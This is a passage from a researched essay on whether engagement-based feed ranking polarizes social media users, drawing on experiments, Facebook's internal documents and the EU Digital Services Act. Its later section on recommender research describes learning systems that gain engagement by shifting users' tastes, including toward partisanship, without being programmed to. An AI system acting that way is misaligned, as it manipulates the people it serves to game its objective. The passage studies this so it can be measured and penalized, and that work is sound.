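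Clementson's reasoning about misinformation also applies to hostile posts if ranking favours them. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranking raised the hostile share of tweets from 8.5% to 11.6%, multiplying the odds that a tweet is hostile by about 1.4. Suppose writers then copy the tweets they see succeeding, until their own are as hostile as the ranked feed was. Ranking multiplies the odds by 1.4 again, and writers copy the result. After five such rounds, 34% of tweets in the chronological feed would be hostile. An audit in any round would show the same 1.4-fold effect of ranking on the odds, but not the roughly fourfold growth in hostility in both feeds over time.

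This example is illustrative, and its outcome depends on how readily writers adapt. If they made only a tenth of the adjustment each round, hostile tweets would reach about 10% instead of 34%.

Some evidence supports the individual steps. The audits show that ranking can favour hostile posts. Writers also seem to pay attention to ranking, since Hutchinson's article advertised "key posting strategies" in its title and X reportedly checks for posts that fish for replies. In Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's model in *Ranking for engagement*, users' behaviour and the ranking affect each other, and giving likes and reshares more weight amplifies misinformation. None of this shows how much of the hostility on a platform exists because ranking rewarded it.

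It is also uncertain whether writers learn to be hostile from engagement-based ranking. Munger, a critic of the Meta experiments, argues that the largest effect of social media by far is the feedback that audiences give to the people who produce content. Writers receive likes and angry replies under a chronological feed too, so if this feedback teaches them to be hostile, ending engagement-based ranking would weaken the effect but not remove it. *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats algorithms and the creators whom audiences trust as separate layers of influence.

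Researchers could test Clementson's argument by following the same writers before and after a platform changes its ranking, and comparing them with writers on a platform that made no change. They would also need to track newcomers and people who quit. The supply of hostile posts can grow without any writer learning to be more hostile, if hostile writers gain followers and stay while others quit.

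### Effects that build up and effects that fade

The effect measured in a short experiment can be larger or smaller than the long-term effect. Suppose each week on Facebook adds a little to a user's hostility, and a fixed share of the accumulated hostility fades each week. When the user leaves, the additions stop but the fading continues. The table shows how much of the total would disappear in five weeks, and how large the total would have to be to produce the drop of 0.031 standard deviations that Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues estimated for Facebook.

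| Share that fades each week | Gone after five weeks | Total effect of Facebook (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.63 |

Affective polarization in the United States rose by 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. If Facebook's effects on its users fade quickly, the experiment captured almost all of them, and their total is trivial compared with that rise. The same measurement would also be consistent with an effect more than half as large as the whole rise if the effects fade very slowly. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, but the age trends make the second hard to believe unless older people were affected in some other way.

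Effects can also shrink while a treatment continues. People may notice a calmer feed at first and then get used to it, or go to another platform for the arguments they miss. Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment on X was too short to detect this. Changes in habits can outlast an experiment. In the last weeks of 2020, people whom Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had paid to leave Facebook still spent 23% less time there than the control group. But the extra news viewing in Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment soon shrank. If feelings towards the other party adapt similarly, a ranking that warms them by two degrees in its first week could have a much smaller effect after a year.

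## Whether platform operators gain from dividing their users

Facebook's owner took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all from advertisers who paid for users' attention (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). Such a company gains from division if the posts that hold users' attention also divide them. Pariser assumed that agreeable posts hold attention best, while many critics of social media think conflict does. Operators reply that division costs them money by driving away users and advertisers. An owner may also accept a financial loss to pursue political aims.

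### Agreeable posts and hostile posts

The evidence is mixed on whether platforms profit from showing users content they agree with. People like and repost content that matches their values, and they click more often on news from their own side. But when Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook by a third, time on the platform did not change significantly. On a copy of YouTube, politically slanted recommendations kept some moderates watching longer and made others leave sooner. People may enjoy content they agree with without spending more time on a platform that shows them more of it.

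Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether hostility keeps people on a platform. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, and recorded their activity on desktop computers for two weeks. For the next six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, who were not told. A program estimated what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything above 30%, or 7% of all posts, comments and replies.

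| Measure | Change when toxic text was hidden |
|---|---|
| Average toxicity of what people saw | −73% |
| Index of engagement on all three platforms | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other sites where nothing was hidden | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts on Facebook | −30% |
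| Toxicity of participants' own posts on Twitter | −25% |

Facebook charged about $6.72 per thousand ads shown in the United States in 2022. At that price, showing 2.3 fewer ads a day cost it about 1.5 cents per user each day, or $5.60 a year. That adds up to a large sum across hundreds of millions of users.

Participants may have used the platforms less partly because they had less to read. The extension hid posts, whereas an operator would fill the gaps with other posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues respond that departing from a platform's own ranking doesn't automatically reduce use, and cite Nyhan and colleagues' result. But Facebook could fill the gaps in Nyhan and colleagues' feeds, so that result doesn't fully answer the objection.

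A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people avoids the problem. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, although they earned nothing extra for it. Yet they tended to ask for more money to read further hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones. People can evidently be curious about hostile posts they would rather not have seen. Participants did not ask for more money to read posts that were profane but not hateful, and they found these more entertaining than clean versions of the same posts.

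These results support the view that hostile posts are profitable, at least for six weeks, but they do not show that platforms profit from a divided population. The label "toxic" covers rudeness about football as well as politics, and the researchers did not measure whether people who dislike the other party more are worth more to advertisers.

A much larger experiment in India led to a bigger drop in use, but it provides weaker evidence about hostility. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users in which a platform resembling TikTok replaced its ranking with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the platform by 35%. Random selection also removes the other benefits of ranking, such as finding a user's favourite music, so the 35% drop mostly measures the value of personalization. Because use fell by more than toxic exposure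 did, people may have seen fewer toxic posts mainly because they saw fewer posts overall. Users who had been most interested in toxic content used the platform less and looked for the posts it no longer showed them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

An operator can also end up promoting conflict while pursuing another goal. In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that the company would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing is bad for well-being.

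Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained describe a further motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, four long comments in a quarrel counted as much as 120 likes.

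The change met Facebook's business needs. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019, described in a CNN story carried by KVIA, the change also quickly helped with Facebook's engagement problem. "Engagement" therefore covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions, and Facebook gave up some time on the platform for more activity.

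The new ranking also changed what other people wrote. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading while its other work struggled. One post, about things that white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. A party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are more direct evidence that writers adapt to ranking than Clementson's argument is, because the writers themselves described adapting.

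Still, the parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, and nobody compared them with similar parties unaffected by the change. Peretti also had a reason to blame Facebook, because his company had lost 13% of its traffic. The 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, also cited in the story, covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

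Facebook's incentives are clearer from how it responded once it knew of the problem. Its data scientists traced part of the trouble to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020, the company removed this boost for posts about health and civic matters after finding in tests that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed a wider change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

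The company disputed the conclusions drawn from these documents. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The latter claim matches the population trends. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said people exploit any system of this kind and that a team works to limit the damage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of deliberately mischaracterizing the company's work and attributing false motives to its leaders.

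The documents are consistent with the view that Facebook did not set out to divide anyone, learned that its ranking rewarded anger, and corrected this where it expected to lose little by doing so. A journalist selected them from a large archive, and they concern decisions made between 2017 and 2021. But the memo about Stepanov's proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that less divisive posts always served Facebook's commercial interest.

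### What hostility costs an operator

Clegg argued for that idea in Platformer's interview *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*. Major advertisers had boycotted Facebook in the summer of 2020 because they thought it was doing too little about hate speech. Clegg also argued that a company hoping to keep its users for 10 or 20 years has no reason to feed them a "sugar rush" of polarizing content. He said that seven or eight of every 10,000 pieces of content people see are hate speech.

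As that figure shows, the advertisers objected to only a small share of content. In the toxic-content experiment, 7% of posts and comments were above the threshold, roughly ninety times the share that Clegg gave for hate speech. The two numbers use different definitions and cover different users, but the gap suggests that an operator could remove everything advertisers boycott over and still carry a great deal of hostility. The company earned its $86 billion in the same year as the boycott.

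X is a harsher test, because many advertisers objected to the state of the platform after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand ads there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a sign that advertisers respond only weakly to toxic content. But a 61% fall is not obviously a weak response, even if it lasted only a year. Prices alone also don't show how many ads X sold, how much money it lost or whether the same advertisers came back.

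Users could also punish an operator. In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% the chronological feed. An operator that sells ads shows most of them to its heaviest users, so switching to chronological feeds could lose it money. The poll can't show whether liking ranked feeds leads people to use social media heavily or heavy use leads them to like ranked feeds. Stated dislike of algorithmic feeds is also a poor guide to behaviour, as people used Facebook less when they got a chronological feed.

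Both sides of this argument could be right, because dividing users could benefit an operator in the short term and hurt it later. A quarrel may keep someone reading that day but contribute to their leaving the platform years later. A six-week experiment will detect the extra reading but not the departure. An operator that judges each ranking change by a test of a few weeks will have the same problem.

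### Owners with political aims

An owner who wants to influence politics may care less about either effect. This suspicion mainly concerns X, where ranking boosted Musk's tweets more than anyone else's and the ranked feed later moved some users towards conservative positions.

Neither finding establishes a motive. Musk's tweets drew enormous engagement, which would raise them under ordinary ranking too, though perhaps not by as much. X's ranking code doesn't include political leaning, but the company could still have a political aim, since an operator can favour a side through its rules on removing posts, its choice of training data or a boost for particular accounts. Internal messages, or a record of changes to individual accounts' scores, would be better evidence.

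Conservatives have made the opposite accusation against Facebook. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative video. In the first half of 2018, the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic while ABC News lost 12%. But Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%, so the losses don't follow a simple political pattern.

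A platform owner who wants one party to win would prefer to persuade everybody rather than divide them. Division would help such an owner if anger brought supporters out to vote or kept the other side's voters at home. None of the experiments on feeds shows an owner pursuing that strategy.

### What an operator intends and what its system learns

A platform's ranking can have effects its owner did not intend, so even a complete record of the owner's intentions would not show what the ranking does. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to sleep by boosting videos in which celebrities urged them to do so. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by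 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The operator meant the campaign to reduce engagement, but it supplied the missing data. When users responded, the system recommended more videos of the same kind, and people stayed up to watch them, which increased engagement.

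In this case the system probably discovered a taste that people already had. A recommender could also gain by creating one. Suppose it will show a user one post today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on mild posts with a probability of 0.5 and on partisan posts with a probability of 0.4. But seeing a partisan post today gives the user a taste for them, which raises the probability of clicking on one tomorrow to 0.7.

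| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if tastes had stayed the same | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, then mild | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Partisan, then partisan | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

A system that maximizes only the next click shows the mild post both days. One that maximizes total clicks over both days gets 0.1 fewer today but 0.2 more tomorrow, and changes the user's taste. No one has programmed it to make people partisan. If moderate tastes produced the most clicks, the same system would make people more moderate.

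Restricting a system's goal to the next click may not prevent this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system's learning method keeps the system from acting on it. They showed that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive even when the goal stays the same.

Their demonstration uses a simulated news site where reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it, and where users visit less often if they get articles they don't care for. A recommender that predicts clicks accurately scores well, whether it does so by learning its users' interests, by making those interests more predictable, or by losing the users who are hard to predict. The researchers trained some recommenders alone and others in groups of 20. Every ten steps, an outer procedure compared the recommenders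 in each group and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

Recommenders trained in groups predicted clicks better than those trained alone, but they also changed users' interests faster and further, and more quickly changed the mix of users who stayed on the site. They caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained alone, though only when accuracy was above 60%. The procedure that selected among the grouped recommenders had rewarded versions that benefited from the changes they caused. Operators do something similar when they run several versions of a ranking for weeks and keep the one that people use most, so this selection could introduce an incentive that isn't in the ranking formula.

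Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving each recommender to a different set of users so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how a recommender would change users' tastes before it is released. The method trains a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new system. It then values the recommended items by the preferences users end up with, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last column of the small example above uses the first two of these measures. Counting original tastes as well makes the mild posts the better choice, by 2.0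 to 1.9.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 simulated users at a time. The table shows total engagement over ten recommendations under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Final preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement and the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

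The long-run recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made their choices easier to predict. Judged by their original tastes, what it showed them had no value. Adding the other two measures to its goal largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Few operators would consider that loss slight, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower engagement.

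Neither simulation shows how strong the incentive is in practice, because the researchers built both so that the platform would gain by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs on real platforms. Platforms do use some of the techniques involved. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify optimizes parts of its recommender for listening habits that form over months, and YouTube and Meta have published work on similar methods. But a listening habit isn't a political opinion, and a system that finds music someone will love for years may be serving that person well.

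None of this work shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's politics to engage them. This would be difficult to show because a recommender that creates a taste can leave much the same record of clicks as one that discovers it. Researchers would need to compare a recommender trained for long-run engagement with one trained for the next click, and survey users' views before and after they use either one.

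### Whether less division has to mean less engagement

In theory, if an operator has already tuned its ranking to maximize engagement, a small reduction in hostility should reduce engagement very little. Near that maximum, the loss of engagement grows with the square of the change in ranking, while the benefit grows in proportion to the change. For example, if removing the entire boost for hostile posts would reduce engagement by 10%, removing a tenth of the boost would reduce it by about 0.1% and achieve roughly a tenth of the benefit. This argument assumes that engagement changes smoothly with the ranking, and it may not hold for large changes.

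If the operator's current feed doesn't already maximize engagement, a less divisive one could even raise it. In theory, Chitra and Musco's penalty on concentrated changes reduces division with little loss to the operator, though their choice of baseline favors the remedy.

Berman and Katona's *The Impact of Curation Algorithms on Social Network Content Quality and Structure* models a platform where content producers and consumers both respond to the ranking. Consumers decide how many friends to follow, and producers decide how much effort to put into quality. Content differs in flavour, which suits some people and not others, and in quality, which everybody values.

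The 2020 version of *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* finds that curation makes what people consume more polarized if their connections stay fixed. But curation also changes whom people follow. People who read everything their friends post have to choose friends carefully, but a good filter removes dull posts, so they can follow many more people. Having more followers also gives producers more reason to improve quality, and better quality leads people to follow more accounts. Producers end up worse off because they all work harder to take attention from one another.

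Whether curation divides users depends on what the algorithm selects for. An algorithm that matches content perfectly to users' tastes creates a filter bubble when quality is easy to improve, while one that selects for quality increases connections and lowers polarization. An operator that could recognize quality could therefore improve its product without dividing its users. Recognizing quality is hard in politics, because partisans disagree about which posts are good. Bridging-based ranking is meant to address this by counting only the value that both sides see in a post.

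In this model, "polarization" means how much people's reading differs, so the result concerns exposure, not opinions. Germano and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result with a model that rewards likes and reshares instead of quality. Facebook's experience with MSI suggests that the choice of reward also matters in practice.

In experiments, making feeds less divisive has had mixed effects on engagement. Hiding toxic posts reduced it, but showing less like-minded content did not. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook and Reddit but increased use of X. On Bluesky, how much people posted, liked or shared did not differ significantly between the engagement-based feed and the other feeds, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Brady argues that platforms can reduce hostility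 without making their product worse.

The differences make sense if engagement depends on what replaces the hostile posts. Leaving an empty space reduces engagement, and a random post may reduce it more, but a civil post that interests the user may not reduce it at all. The length of the experiment also matters. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to respond fully to a platform change, longer than the toxic-content experiment lasted.

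Even a 1% loss may still be too much for an operator whose rivals accept none. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), points out that an algorithm that improves discussion has little value if users leave the platform. In the toxic-content experiment, participants spent more time on sites that had not changed. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for the others to change first, even if all would prefer a calmer public.

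### What the Digital Services Act changes

A rule that binds competing platforms removes part of this disadvantage. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Under Article 38, for each recommender system they use, they must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

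The law leaves operators a good deal of freedom. The obvious way to comply is to offer a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. A list of the most popular posts in a country would also avoid profiling, but it could be full of quarrels. Operators can also keep the profiled feed as the default, and most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had kept that default on X.

An option that users can't easily find or keep has even less effect. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled on a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, about the alternatives to the profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had made these alternatives hard to reach, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to offer Dutch users a simple, lasting choice of feed.

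In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these violations concerned the feed. In January 2026 the Commission widened an existing investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok. The next month it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its highly personalized recommendations, was addictive and broke the law.

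The experiments that switched ranking off give little reason to expect the alternative feed to reduce polarization, but it gives users more control, which is worth having for its own sake.

Other parts of the act address platforms' incentives more directly. Very large platforms must assess each year whether their services, including their recommenders, harm civic debate or elections, and must reduce serious risks. A regulator could use this duty to question decisions like Facebook's choice to keep boosting divisive reshares because stopping might reduce engagement. The act also gives approved researchers a right to request internal data to study such risks, so the questions they can investigate need no longer depend on a company's permission.
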